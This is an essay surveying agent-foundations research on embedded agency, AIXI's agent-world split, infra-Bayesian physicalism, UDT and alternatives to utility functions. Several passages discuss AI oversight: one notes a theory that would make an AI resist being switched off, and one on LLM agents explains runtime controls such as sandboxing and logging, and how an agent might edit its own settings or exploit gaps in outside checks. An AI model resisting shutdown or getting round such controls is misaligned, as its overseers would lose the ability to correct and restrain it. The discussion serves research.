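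The principle follows from combining the test for running programs with worst-case reasoning. An agent can become certain that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of the universe could still reveal it. Kosoy imagines something smaller than quantum fields that encodes suffering people. Suppose the agent loses 1 if a certain program runs and nothing if it doesn't. For every action, the agent's set of possibilities includes one in which the program runs, so the worst case is always a loss of 1, and the preference gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another.

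For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. This is nearly the reverse of the anvil problem. But Kosoy and Appel noticed that it would be a bad feature in an AI that people may need to switch off. It also fits human values poorly. One reader pointed out that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death or the destruction of the universe, and asked how the theory could describe them. Kosoy said she did not know. In the interview she called the principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

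She and Appel thought the most plausible reply was that humans are not perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so. Another possible reply was that something is wrong with the mathematics. A third was that nobody can be certain that death is the end, so a person who prefers death to agony may be giving some weight to an afterlife that isn't so bad. A fourth was to accept the principle and its consequences. They also argued that the principle might do little harm in practice. An AI that adopted a person's goals in this form would go wrong mainly when choosing between total destruction and something worse, or when creating several separate worlds, some of them terrible.

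The first reply is reasonable as a remark about people, but it doesn't help an AI that is supposed to share their values. The afterlife reply seems strained, because someone can prefer a painless death to torture without any view about what happens after death. A year after publication, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew of required accepting something strange.

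She later found a way to remove the principle. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains the new method and credits her with all the mathematics. The original method, now called the liberal one, keeps every possibility consistent with a hypothesis, including the possibility that the universe runs every program. The new, conservative method starts from the possibilities in which as little as possible is running. Roughly, it assumes that the universe does not run a program unless the hypothesis gives a reason to think it does. An agent can then prefer that a program not run, and a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the best-off copy.

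The one remaining condition is that a hypothesis can specify the result of a computation with confidence only if something in the universe performs that computation. For instance, an agent cannot be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 in a universe where nothing depends on the answer.

The revision also has a drawback. Under the liberal method, more information can only narrow the possibilities, but under the conservative method it can bring back one the agent had ruled out. Suppose a program has two possible outputs and the physical world has only one possible state. An agent that uses the conservative method and knows nothing about the output concludes that the physical world has no connection with the program and does not run it. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the world does run the program. Kosoy also thinks part of the old principle survives as a limit on learning,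 because an agent may learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

The 2025 post calls the lack of a theory of learning the biggest remaining gap. In 2022 Kosoy could only sketch the kind of result she expected, which was that an agent able to learn which universe it is in through a harmless experiment would do about as well as if it had known from the start. Nobody had proved a general result of this kind by 2025. The post cites as support for the theory that a solution to the towel problem also addresses unobserved goals, embeddedness and several other puzzles. This is some evidence, but many of those puzzles come from describing the world through one agent's percepts, so any theory that drops that description would probably affect them together.

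### A line that engineers draw on purpose

Engineers often want a sharp line, because they can inspect and restrict whatever crosses it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the split as a design decision in agents built on large language models. Such an agent consists of a model trained mainly to predict text and a surrounding program, the *runtime*, that turns the text into actions. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest train to Paris. The runtime writes a prompt containing the request and a list of tools. The model outputs text that specifies a search. The runtime checks that the search is allowed, runs it and adds the results to the next prompt. This cycle repeats until a stopping rule applies.

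The *Cartesian cut* is the interface between the model and the runtime. The term implies nothing about minds. The runtime holds the permissions, the memory and the rules for retrying and stopping, and the model receives information about them only when the runtime puts it into text. In the brain, by contrast, the parts that predict are densely connected to the parts that handle memory and movement, and prediction evolved because it improved the control of behaviour.

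The split has benefits. Text records the results of much human trial and error, so a model trained on it starts with much competence that an agent would otherwise have to gain by acting. Developers can give the model a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code, and can test each tool separately. They can also log what the agent does, limit how often it acts, confine it to an isolated computer and block particular tools without retraining the model. These measures work because everything the model does must pass through a narrow channel that a program can read.

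The same narrow channel also causes problems. If the model's uncertainty matters for the next step, somebody has to foresee this and provide a way to express it in words. Small changes to the wording of a prompt or the format of the memory can alter the agent's behaviour considerably, even when the task stays the same. A model's abilities are hard to assess in advance because it may look less capable than it is until somebody improves the runtime. Its written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what produced its decision, so the channel can seem more transparent than it is. A model that learned from records of other people's actions may misjudge the effects of its own, with errors that add up over a long task.

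*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* compares three places to put control.

| Design | Who or what controls action | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | People and institutions, with the model as adviser | The system cannot act by itself | People rely on bad or manipulative advice |
| Cartesian agents | A model and a separate runtime | Developers can add, test and restrict tools | Small changes to the interface alter behaviour |
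| Integrated agents | Mostly the trained system itself | Better adaptation to the results of its actions | Harder to inspect and restrain |

The essay reports no experiments of its own and leaves open which design will work best. Its case for the middle design is strongest where developers need to control what a system may do, because a rule in the runtime applies regardless of what the model has learned.

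The line between the model and the runtime differs from the one AIXI assumes, because it separates two pieces of software that are both in the world. The runtime enforces this line, so it holds only as long as the runtime works and the model can't alter it. If the agent has a tool for editing files, and the runtime keeps the agent's memory or settings in those files, the agent can change its own later inputs by an ordinary action.

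Training can move the line as well. When developers reward a model for the results of long tasks with tools, it may learn when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from mistakes, all of which rules in the runtime used to determine. Companies may also sell the model and runtime as one product, in which the line still exists but is hidden from outside developers. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will keep moving into the trained system unless people deliberately resist this. Agents with more learned control should depend less on the details of their prompts, but they may also learn to exploit gaps in the checks that remain outside the trained system.

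## What made the criticism possible inside one lineage?

MIRI's researchers built a research programme on an objection to the dualistic model that most of its users never raised. The documents suggest five explanations. AIXI was defined precisely enough for a critic to identify the faulty assumption. MIRI wanted to understand AI that modifies itself. Its members already believed that minds are physical, they respected people who admitted to being confused, and they were in contact with the researchers who had developed AIXI. No study has tested any of these explanations directly. Most of the evidence comes from the participants' own accounts of their work, which are better evidence of what they thought they were doing than of why they succeeded.

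### The target and the goal

Bensinger chose AIXI partly because it was exact. He told a critic that he began with Solomonoff induction to tie his posts to the published literature and a precise formalism, and that AIXI made the faults more vivid. *The Problem with AIXI* credits Hutter's theory with making discussions of AGI more rigorous and precise.

In his 2013 interview with MIRI, Orseau complained that nobody had formalised Schmidhuber's Gödel machine well enough to say whether and how it works. Yudkowsky's 2004 criticism of that machine ended in open questions, whereas his 2003 criticism of AIXI-tl ended in a game with payoffs that anyone could check.

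The exactness of AIXI's equation probably explains why the criticism of AIXI took the form of small games and theorems, but it doesn't explain who made the criticism. AIXI's admirers knew the same equation. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, also has exact models that separate agent from environment, and most of its researchers are happy to work with them.

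The goal of building self-modifying AI explains the criticism better. Soares wrote in 2014 that any agent capable of an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, must be able to acquire computing power and redesign itself while keeping its goals stable. AIXI's theory can't be used to study this, because AIXI chooses its actions on the assumption that it will remain AIXI. Soares said that, left to himself, he would note this limitation and move on from AIXI. Someone who wants a program to win at Pacman doesn't have this reason to abandon the model.

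The objections of 2002 and 2003 fit this explanation less well. Dai's was about rewards and Yudkowsky's was about copies, and neither requires an agent that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky already wanted to build self-improving AI by then, so the goal may have shaped how he read Hutter's definition, but nothing he wrote in that exchange shows that it did. Schmidhuber pursued a similar goal by designing a machine that rewrites its own code, not by attacking dualism. The goal better explains why MIRI kept working on the problem than how anyone first saw it.

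### Beliefs and habits

Bensinger presented *Solomonoff Cartesianism* as a follow-up to earlier posts, including an essay on reductionism, the view that complex things are nothing beyond their parts. He said AIXI shows how easily people neglect reductionism when they specify what they want from an AGI. To a reader with this background, a formula that separates the mind from the world looks like the old philosophical mistake of Cartesian dualism.

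The belief that minds are physical is very common in AI, however. Orseau told MIRI that "we all know" an intelligent program would be part of the world and computed by it. Researchers kept the ordinary framework anyway because it was convenient. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that AI researchers replaced the old division between mental and physical substance with one between software and hardware. If he is right, people can be physicalists about minds and still build dualistic models of them. MIRI's researchers may have differed in treating physicalism as a requirement for a formal theory.

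The evidence about confusion comes mainly from Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 sequence. They write that both MIRI's 2014 agenda and their own list of problems came from asking which aspects of real-world optimisation seemed most confusing. They recommend curiosity because it encourages people to re-check assumptions. They warn that someone who thinks only about practical strategy will be tempted to rely on doubtful premises to reach firmer ground sooner. A LessWrong commenter reported that Garrabrant had said he did not understand what "naturalized agency" means, though it is the central concept of his field.

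Garrabrant described his working habits at greater length in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, another of Filan's podcast interviews. After finishing Cartesian frames, he asked what the theory was missing. It took as basic the function that turns a pair of options into a world, and he thought this function should come from something simpler. He also wanted to know what it meant to vary the agent's option while holding the environment's fixed. Working on that question led him to finite factored sets. For Garrabrant, reductionism means going down one more step when the pieces don't fit together, not going all the way down to atoms. He will also keep using a framework he knows is wrong as long as it gives him good ideas, and if correcting it makes the ideas stop, he undoes the correction.

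All of this evidence dates from 2018 or later, when the criticism was at least fifteen years old. In his 2003 posts, Yudkowsky said he had spotted the flaw in somebody else's theory as soon as he read it, which is hardly an admission of confusion. Not everyone in the group welcomed working through the problem slowly and in public, either. In 2014 a defender of UDT asked Bensinger whether he was spending a lot of time writing up something already solved. A tolerance for confusion can't explain the original complaint about AIXI, though it may well explain how that complaint grew into doubts about what it means to choose.

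### Contact with AIXI's defenders

The critics were in contact with AIXI's defenders from early on. In 2002 Dai replied to an announcement by Hutter, and Legg replied to Yudkowsky's challenge in the same discussion. Three AIXI researchers read Bensinger's drafts in 2014. One of them, in a comment posted under *The Problem with AIXI*, called the dialogue "way more thoughtful than the average critic of AIXI", though he also thought it read like the raw transcript of a conversation. The contact had evidently changed the argument, since another specialist remarked that Bensinger now admitted his earlier post was naive and that the new dialogue already dealt with some of the specialist's own answers.

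Soares also had a diplomatic motive. He thought ignoring AIXI was a poor way to form relationships with other AGI researchers, some of whom found it very interesting, so he set out specific problems with it and pointed to directions he would be glad to collaborate on. Collaboration followed in 2016, when Leike, who worked on AIXI with Hutter, joined Taylor and Fallenstein to solve the grain of truth problem. In 2025 Hutter himself worked with Wyeth to test whether embeddedness makes a version of AIXI fail. Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, also extended reflective oracles, which MIRI's researchers had invented to repair AIXI, and proposed the result as a possible gold standard for agents that must predict one another.

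This is the best documented of the five explanations, but it mostly explains the quality of the criticism. The specialists made Bensinger distinguish what Hutter's formula implies from what he merely expected a physical AIXI to do, but they did not give him the idea. Orseau and Ring put an agent inside its world without citing Yudkowsky or Dai, so contact was not necessary for seeing the problem either. None of the five explains why Yudkowsky objected on a first reading when other people with the same equation did not.

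### Was it self-criticism?

Hutter developed AIXI outside MIRI, and MIRI's founder objected to it from 2003. Researchers who joined MIRI later inherited the objection and never had to give up a belief in AIXI, so in criticizing it they were not correcting a mistake in their own foundations. Soares's shrug is what one would expect from someone in that position.

Orseau and Ring have a better claim to have criticised AIXI from within. Orseau used AIXI-like models throughout his work. In the interview in which he explained AIXI's dualism, he also called the theory a "tour de force" and said that nobody who failed to understand this could seriously hope to tackle AGI.

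Yudkowsky conceded in 2014 that he could write MIRI's own decision theory, UDT, as an equation only in a version that chooses among policies, which are maps from sensory inputs to actions. Such a map needs a fixed list of inputs. An agent with a one-bit sensor and two available actions has two possible inputs and therefore $2^2 = 4$ policies. Adding a second one-bit sensor gives it four possible inputs and $2^4 = 16$ policies. None of the original four policies uses the new sensor, and the equation doesn't specify how the agent should get from those four to the sixteen.

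A defender of UDT who had attended two of MIRI's workshops on decision theory did not see the difficulty. He said a pre-processor could encode any sensory data in a digital format and pass it on. He asked whether this counted as a Cartesian boundary, and why anyone needed to handle cases without one. Yudkowsky asked in reply what happens when somebody adds a new sensor. He thought UDT might cope by having the agent build a successor with a different list of inputs, but that this would raise the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty of trusting a successor's proofs. Eleven years after the challenge to AIXI-tl, people close to MIRI still disagreed about whether the boundary in their own theory was a fault.

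The group had also taken Solomonoff induction seriously as an ideal. Bensinger's attack on it came after an "intuitive explanation" of the method on the same forum. He accepted that if Solomonoff induction gave flawless answers, it would be a standard for judging human and artificial reasoning even though nobody could run it. Another participant proposed a measure of intelligence to replace the one based on AIXI, but he still used Solomonoff's prior. He applied it to descriptions of the universe instead of to an agent's percepts, which removes part of the dualism and keeps the preference for short programs.

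Demski and Garrabrant included themselves in their criticism. They wrote that dualistic assumptions appear "all over our current best theories of rational agency", and that "we" seem to be working with the wrong basic concepts. This seems fair. It is reasonable to call MIRI researchers' criticism of their own decision theory and ideal of learning "self-criticism", though not their criticism of AIXI. The term fits Garrabrant best. He found fault with his own Cartesian frames, and he told AXRP that he was dissatisfied with logical induction, which he had helped create, because it is built on top of time and he didn't yet know what time is.

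### How newcomers learned the criticism

Bensinger wrote his introductory posts partly for people new to MIRI's workshops. He also cared what newcomers read because he mainly worried that Cartesian designs were "shiny objects" that might occupy the people with the right tastes and skills for building a transparent AI while some cruder project, with no interest in AIXI, succeeded first. He wasn't very afraid of the designs themselves, because he doubted that anyone could turn one into a working general intelligence.

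Bensinger taught largely by answering objections. One reader of the dialogue with Xia would have loved to have it right after first learning about AIXI. Another kept finding Xia's objections quite reasonable until he reached Bensinger's reply. This method teaches effectively, but a reader who meets the theory and its refutation on the same day has little chance to find out how good the theory is. Although the specialists' comments appeared under the posts, researchers presumed without proof for years afterwards that joint AIXI would fail.

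The comment that passed on Garrabrant's admission gives an idea of what reached the wider forum. The commenter introduced the distinction between Cartesian and naturalized agents as something that "MIRI people talk about". He stated as fact that humans, and any AI they build, are naturalized agents, but said that nobody had a toy model worth calling "naturalized AIXI". Readers therefore got a brief verdict on AIXI and also learned that its critics had nothing comparable to offer.

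### Other routes to the same doubt

AI researchers had attacked related assumptions long before AIXI existed. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built robots out of many small modules with no central planner and no central model of the world. One insect-like robot lifts its leg higher when the leg meets an obstacle, without representing the obstacle or planning a way round it. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the older approach arose partly because the design of ordinary computers had strongly influenced how researchers thought about thinking. He also argued that intelligence in living things works quite differently.

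Philip Agre made a more philosophical case, also from inside MIT. In the late 1980s he and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that plays a video game. It identifies objects by their role in what it is doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me", and has no full model of the game. In his 1997 book *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre argued that the field's vocabulary placed the mind inside and the world outside, and that this had limited which programs people thought to build. He had trained in the tradition he criticised, so his work was self-criticism in a fuller sense than MIRI's attack on AIXI.

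Brooks and Agre objected to detailed internal models and elaborate planning, which was not quite MIRI's objection. Pengi is outside its game, just as Alexei is, and nothing in the game can damage the program. A robot that lifts its leg by reflex raises no question about what it should do if somebody can read its code. Their work does show that people can come to distrust the separation of mind and world without an exact theory to attack or any interest in self-modifying AI.

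Yudkowsky knew of Brooks's work and thought little of it. In his essay *Selling Nonapples*, he compares rejecting central planning to a business plan to sell "nonapples" instead of apples, because it leaves open what to do instead. The complaint partly applies to MIRI too, since an agent without well-defined inputs and outputs is also described by what it lacks, and the 2018 sequence offers no design for one.

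*Embedded Agency* cites Orseau and Ring but not Brooks or Agre. Garrabrant told Filan that he is not "a particularly scholarly person" and finds it hard to work out what other people have already done. When he wanted to know whether his idea of factoring a set was new, he counted the factorizations of sets of each size and searched for the resulting sequence in an online encyclopedia of about 300,000 integer sequences, but didn't find it. This is a good test for an idea in combinatorics, but a search like this could not have shown him that roboticists had been arguing about agent and world since the 1980s.

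Researchers in reinforcement learning have recently begun to question their own models. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field for modelling environments more carefully than agents and for treating learning as something that ends when the agent has found a solution. They want to drop both habits but keep a more qualified form of a third dogma, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising a reward. They do not count the separation between agent and environment among the dogmas.

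In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to its inputs. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a choice by the observer. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, unless somebody adds a rule about which goals are meaningful. The boundary of a learning program may include its random number generator and its whole neural network, or only the network's last few layers. Which policy is best can depend on where the observer draws the boundary.

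This is close to Garrabrant's view that one can lay many frames over the same possible worlds. Abel and his co-authors reached it through earlier papers on reinforcement learning and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and they do not cite Demski, Garrabrant, Orseau, Agre or Brooks. Their paper is therefore the best evidence that people can reach this view without MIRI's goals or culture. It also shows the drawback of working without contact, since it leaves a precise mathematics of frames to future work, although five years earlier Garrabrant had published a theory of how different boundaries relate to each other.

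The *big world hypothesis* led another group to the problem. It holds that the world is bigger than the agent, so an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed behavior and should keep adapting instead. Researchers usually build this into an experiment by limiting the agent's memory or computing power. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can be arbitrary and lose the benefits of larger agents. They put the agent inside its environment, where it stays smaller than the world however much it grows.

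Lewandowski and colleagues give the Game of Life, which Orseau and Ring had also used, as an example of a suitable environment. A cell's next state depends on itself and its 8 neighbours. Its state two steps from now depends on 24 surrounding cells, and three steps from now on 48. An agent here is a finite set of cells, some for input, some for output and the rest for its internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues recover the dualistic picture as a special case by proving that if the cells outside the internal state that can affect it over a given number of steps are exactly the input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learner that receives observations and sends back actions.

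They then reward the agent for seeking out experiences that it can learn to predict but would predict badly if it stopped learning. An agent that stops learning therefore does worse, whatever its size. In their experiments, standard deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep this up, while simpler linear ones did better as they grew. Lewandowski and colleagues cite both Demski and Garrabrant and Orseau and Ring, so they did not discover embeddedness independently. They also cite Ring's 1994 work on continual learning, published eighteen years before he and Orseau modeled an agent as part of its world.

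Bennett took another route, building on Leike and Hutter's result that AIXI's claim to be optimal depends on the choice of universal machine. He compares this machine to the hardware that interprets a program. If $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the interpreter and $f_3$ the world, success depends on $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, so nobody can judge $f_1$ by itself. His alternative draws on *enactivism*, the view that thinking extends into the body and its surroundings, as when somebody does a sum with pen and paper, and he also quotes Brooks. The comparison with hardware is loose, as he admits, and Leike and Hutter's result applies equally to an AIXI that stands outside its world. Still, he connects two schools that MIRI's researchers had kept apart.

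In most of these cases, the separation between agent and world had begun to hinder something people wanted to do, such as making a robot walk over obstacles or keeping a program learning. MIRI's interest in self-modification is one example. This makes a broader version of the second explanation more plausible, in which people notice an assumption when they take up a problem that it makes harder to solve.

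### What a supervisor could copy

A supervisor can prompt this kind of criticism by giving a student an exact model and asking for the smallest situation in which one of its assumptions causes a failure. Such situations can be very simple. Yudkowsky's game against a copy needs only two players and four payoffs, and Soares's game about heat needs little more than a thermometer. A student who doesn't know where to start could take something the model leaves outside its equations, such as the rule that picks the actions, and ask what would happen if something in the world had access to it.

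Bensinger showed drafts to the people he was criticising and published their answers, a practice that is just as easy to copy. It matters more in agent foundations than in most fields. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes his own work as reading mathematics, pacing about and trying to prove theorems. He finds it hard even to think of a relevant experiment. The closest he comes is searching for papers on his ideas or checking his thoughts with other researchers.

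One critic replied to Altair at length that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that a theory of agents can be tested on humans and existing AI systems. Another reader answered that Einstein and Turing got a long way by thinking, and that most experiments come to nothing too. The critic seems right that a theory of agency should help us understand the agents we already have. But even if Altair is right about experiments, his account leaves other people as the main check on his ideas, so it matters a great deal whether any of them disagree with him.

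Garrabrant's experience seems to suggest the opposite. He told Filan that a year of working mostly alone had been good for him, because he had earlier made the mistake of averaging his opinions with those of the people around him. But those colleagues shared much of his background, which helped them follow his new ideas quickly, whereas Bensinger's specialists had strong incentives to find his errors. A student could reasonably work alone for a while and then take the result to an opponent.

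The parts of this history that depended on one person are harder to plan for. Yudkowsky said he saw a flaw on first reading, and no supervisor can make a student do that. Most students of AI already believe that minds are physical, so teaching them this would add little. A senior researcher can at least admit in front of students to not understanding a central term, as Garrabrant did.

Wyeth inherited the criticism that AIXI fails as an embedded agent and treated it as a conjecture. Any student can do the same with an objection their supervisor considers settled. They can start without a new idea, as long as the claim is written down and someone is willing to ask for the proof.

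## Which related assumptions survived?

Agent-foundations researchers gave up the idea that an agent stands outside its world but kept several assumptions that came with it. In texts written long after Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge, the agent still has a fixed list of inputs, chooses freely from a set of options, maximises a utility function and acts as a single unit. Many researchers also expect one clean theory to cover all agents. Researchers overlooked some of these assumptions for years, but examined others and decided to keep them.

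### A fixed list of inputs

Updateless decision theory (UDT) treats an agent's decision as a logical fact that has consequences wherever something runs the agent's algorithm. Wei Dai, who proposed and defended UDT, asked Bensinger in 2014 whether he was writing up a solved problem. Dai argued that an agent doesn't need a separate bridge hypothesis to connect itself with its experiences if it can work out which parts of the universe depend on its decision.

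Another participant explained how this would save the agent from the anvil. Before acting, a UDT agent predicts what would follow from each output, including how much of the world would still depend on its later outputs. Hardly anything would depend on them once the anvil had landed, so unless the agent has very strange preferences, it will rate this outcome badly and leave the anvil alone. It will also value a faster copy of itself, because the copy would give its later decisions more influence. The argument is informal, but it suggests that a theory can keep fixed inputs and still represent the agent's death, which AIXI's original formula could not do.

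Yudkowsky replied that UDT might be part of a solution. But his equation for it chooses among maps from sensory inputs to actions, so it needs a fixed list of inputs. Sometimes translating between two lists would be enough. Suppose one robot uses 1 for light and 0 for dark, while a second uses the opposite code in both its sensor and its program. If the first adopts the policy "move on 1, stop on 0", that should determine that the second moves on 0 and stops on 1. Yudkowsky agreed in principle that a good enough mathematical reasoner would see this, but nobody has written down such a reasoner.

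Translation doesn't help when somebody adds a sensor, because relabelling can't turn the two possible inputs from a one-bit sensor into the four that two such sensors provide. Dai's proposed pre-processor could leave room for new sensors if a designer reserved ten bits of input from the start. An agent with two actions would then have to choose among $2^{1024}$ policies, deciding in advance how to respond to signals from sensors that nobody has invented. An agent with unlimited time might manage this, but Emmy, the robot in "Embedded Agency", could not.

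Dai's more general defence was that a problem counts as solved if it reduces to another unsolved problem that people must solve anyway. Anyone who builds a general AI will need a theory of uncertainty about mathematical facts, and he hoped that an agent could also use this theory to work out where its own algorithm is running. Bensinger objected that one could merge every problem in AI safety into one by calling them all parts of the utility function, without getting any closer to an answer. Merging problems helps only if the merged problem is easier or people learn something from it. People do learn something about the anvil from Dai's reduction, but it doesn't change the list of inputs.

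Later theories weakened this assumption without removing it. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism describes the universe without mentioning anyone's inputs, but the agent's program still takes a history of observations and returns an action.

The remaining defence is that some separation between agent and world is real. A commenter on Wyeth's *We are confused about agency* (2026) argued that the separation exists only in observers' models. Another replied that a chair's molecules hold together much more strongly than they hold to the floor, and that far more information flows within a brain than between two people exchanging comments. The second argument is better, because a partial separation can still be real and measurable. Where the separation is strong, a fixed list of inputs is a good approximation, though it fails when the agent gains a new sensor.

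### Free choice among options

Cartesian frames derive an agent's inputs and outputs from its options, but they assume that the agent can choose any of those options. Garrabrant says so in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. He makes this assumption because the theory describes what an agent could do. Someone might later add an account of what the agent actually does and what it ought to do.

Garrabrant starts from the facts an agent can make true. This has an advantage over a theory built on outputs, which has to settle whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. Garrabrant can include both, because the speaker can make facts of either kind true.

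It also gives "observe" an odd meaning. The woman in Garrabrant's umbrella example can observe the rain because she can make her choice depend on it. If she gets a machine that can make it rain on a sunny day, whether it rains is no longer independent of what she chooses. She then can't observe the rain in Garrabrant's sense, even though she can still see it. By the same reasoning, an agent that controls everything can't observe anything. Garrabrant accepts this because, in a theory of choices, the closest thing to an input is a fact that choices can depend on.

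"Embedded Agency" itself presents the strongest challenge, the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that can prove what it will do has no clear way to consider the alternative. A frame can contain two rows for a machine that provably always takes the first, and the theory doesn't determine whether the second row describes a real possibility. Shah's remark that frames don't apply directly to deterministic physics points to the same difficulty. Garrabrant's own doubts about what it means to vary an option led him to finite factored sets.

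Nobody has found a theory of choice that doesn't treat at least one choice as free. Orseau and Ring reduced the free choices to one, which a programmer makes before the world starts running, but the agent can't use their definition to decide how to think. Self-AIXI predicts its future actions but still treats its current one as free. Jeffrey thought that a person deliberating has to regard her act as under her control. If he was right, any theory meant to guide deliberation will contain at least one free choice.

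The assumption may also persist out of habit. One LessWrong commenter doubted that alignment researchers have much better intuitions about agency than other AI researchers, because they too spend almost all their lives thinking as if they were fully in control of their choices.

### A utility function to maximise

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argued against a common version of expected utility theory, which he called *reductive utility*. It assumes that an agent's beliefs are about possible worlds, each of which is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and that its preferences are represented by a function that assigns each world a number. It also assumes that a computer program can calculate this function to any desired accuracy, given a full description of a world.

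Demski's main argument against the third part uses the example of a button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A world is a string of digits, with a 1 on the day somebody presses the button and zeros everywhere else. A program that calculates utility can read only finitely many digits before it prints an answer. Suppose it reads a thousand zeros and prints −10. It will also print −10 in the world where somebody presses the button on day 1,001, although the correct answer there is 10. If it instead keeps reading until it finds a 1, it will never print an answer if nobody ever presses the button. So no program can calculate utility for this simple preference.

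A believer in reductive utility could reply that such preferences cause paradoxes and that a theory should exclude them. Demski thinks they may be legitimate, and he uses Jeffrey's theory to show how an agent could have them. In the version he uses, which Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, beliefs and preferences apply to events, such as "it rains tomorrow". A world would be an event that describes everything, and no such event needs to exist, because one can always add more detail. As in Jeffrey's original formula, the value of an event is an average over the ways it could happen, but the agent never has to evaluate a whole world.

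The agent needs only a probability that somebody will press the button, and it updates that probability each day. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that nobody ever will, 1/4 that somebody will on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The expected utility is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After one day without a press, the probability of a later press falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, they fall to 1/5 and −6. Pressing the button now has a utility of 10, so the agent presses it. These calculations are easy, even though no program can calculate the utility of a complete world.

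This argument extends the criticism of dualism to preferences. Reductive utility starts from the whole universe, described from no particular viewpoint, while an agent inside the universe starts from things it can think about. For such an agent, tables and quarks have the same standing, since it infers both from experience. Kosoy and Appel responded to embeddedness in nearly the opposite way, with hypotheses that describe the universe from no one's viewpoint, so taking embeddedness seriously doesn't by itself settle whether to start from the agent's.

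Demski remained close to standard theory. His agent still has coherent expectations about value, and he called the position conservative. He later said that he had wanted to make separate points about beliefs, preferences and computability, and had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". He also said that Richard Jeffrey had reached most of these insights decades earlier.

One reviewer agreed that physical descriptions are an awkward basis for preferences, because an agent would have to redefine what it wants whenever its understanding of physics improved. But the reviewer pointed out that infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses this problem while keeping a utility function. The reviewer also doubted that expectations are usually easier to calculate than utilities. Suppose a random process picks a computer program at the beginning of time, and somebody presses the button on the day the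 program stops. Anyone can simulate the first thousand days, but the probability that somebody ever presses the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no program can calculate.

Demski hoped that logical induction would help, since a logical inductor forms beliefs about questions it can't settle. But such an agent might put off pressing the button forever. Suppose the prize for pressing is 10 today and 11 tomorrow, and the agent is 99 per cent sure that it will eventually press. Waiting seems worth at least 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 10 = 10.79, so it waits. If the prize keeps growing and the agent stays confident enough, it can reason this way every day. Demski concedes that this is coherent and that people would strongly object to a machine that behaved this way. The reviewer's objections don't refute his criticism of reductive utility, but they show that he had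 not yet supplied a full replacement.

Garrabrant went further in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of LessWrong posts from late 2022. It gives a large role to the geometric average, which multiplies values where the ordinary average adds them:

$$G = \prod_i x_i^{\,p_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value in case $i$ and $p_i$ is its weight. Gamblers use this average when they want their money to grow over many bets. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and pays even money. Betting everything on heads gives the highest ordinary average, a factor of 1.2 per toss, but the geometric average is 0 because a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing. Betting a fifth of the money each time gives $1.2^{0.6} \times 0.8^{0.4} \approx 1.02$, about 2 per cent growth per toss.

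The geometric average can also divide influence fairly between people, or between the parts of one mind. Suppose two parts have equal weight, and each of two options gives a different part everything it wants, worth 1, and the other part nothing. The ordinary average of the two parts' expected values is 0.5 for either option and for a coin toss between them. The geometric average is 0 for either option and 0.5 for the coin toss, so an agent that uses it strictly prefers the toss to either option.

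No expected utility maximiser can have this preference, because a lottery is never worth more to it than its best prize. The preference violates the *independence axiom*, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option not reverse someone's preference between them. Garrabrant rejects the axiom, arguing that every defence of it he knows of assumes that an agent, after observing something, stops caring about the worlds where the observation went differently. An agent that follows UDT still cares about those worlds, and he finds it strange that the community that developed UDT became known for taking utility functions so seriously.

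Another commenter gave the example of a stranger who can predict your behaviour and tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks you for 50 dollars. On heads, he gives you a million dollars, but only if you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, you would rather keep the 50 dollars. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 50 = 499,975 dollars, while refusing is worth nothing. If "the prize on heads" counts as the same outcome whether you pay or refuse, mixing it with both options has reversed your preference, which violates the axiom.

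But the prize isn't the same outcome, since whether you get it depends on what you would do on tails. An agent that follows UDT's equation, which averages utilities over worlds, also pays. The example therefore weakens one argument for utility functions without showing that a rational agent can't have one. Garrabrant likewise thinks a rational agent may have a utility function but doesn't need one.

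*Active inference*, a proposal from neuroscience, removes the function in another way. Filan interviewed Kulveit, a co-founder of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, about it in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or move the body until it comes true. Someone who predicts that she will be holding a cup of tea reaches for the cup. Her preferences come from predictions that evolution has fixed, such as those about her body temperature. She also learns new predictions that work like goals, such as that she wears a sweater outdoors when it is cold.

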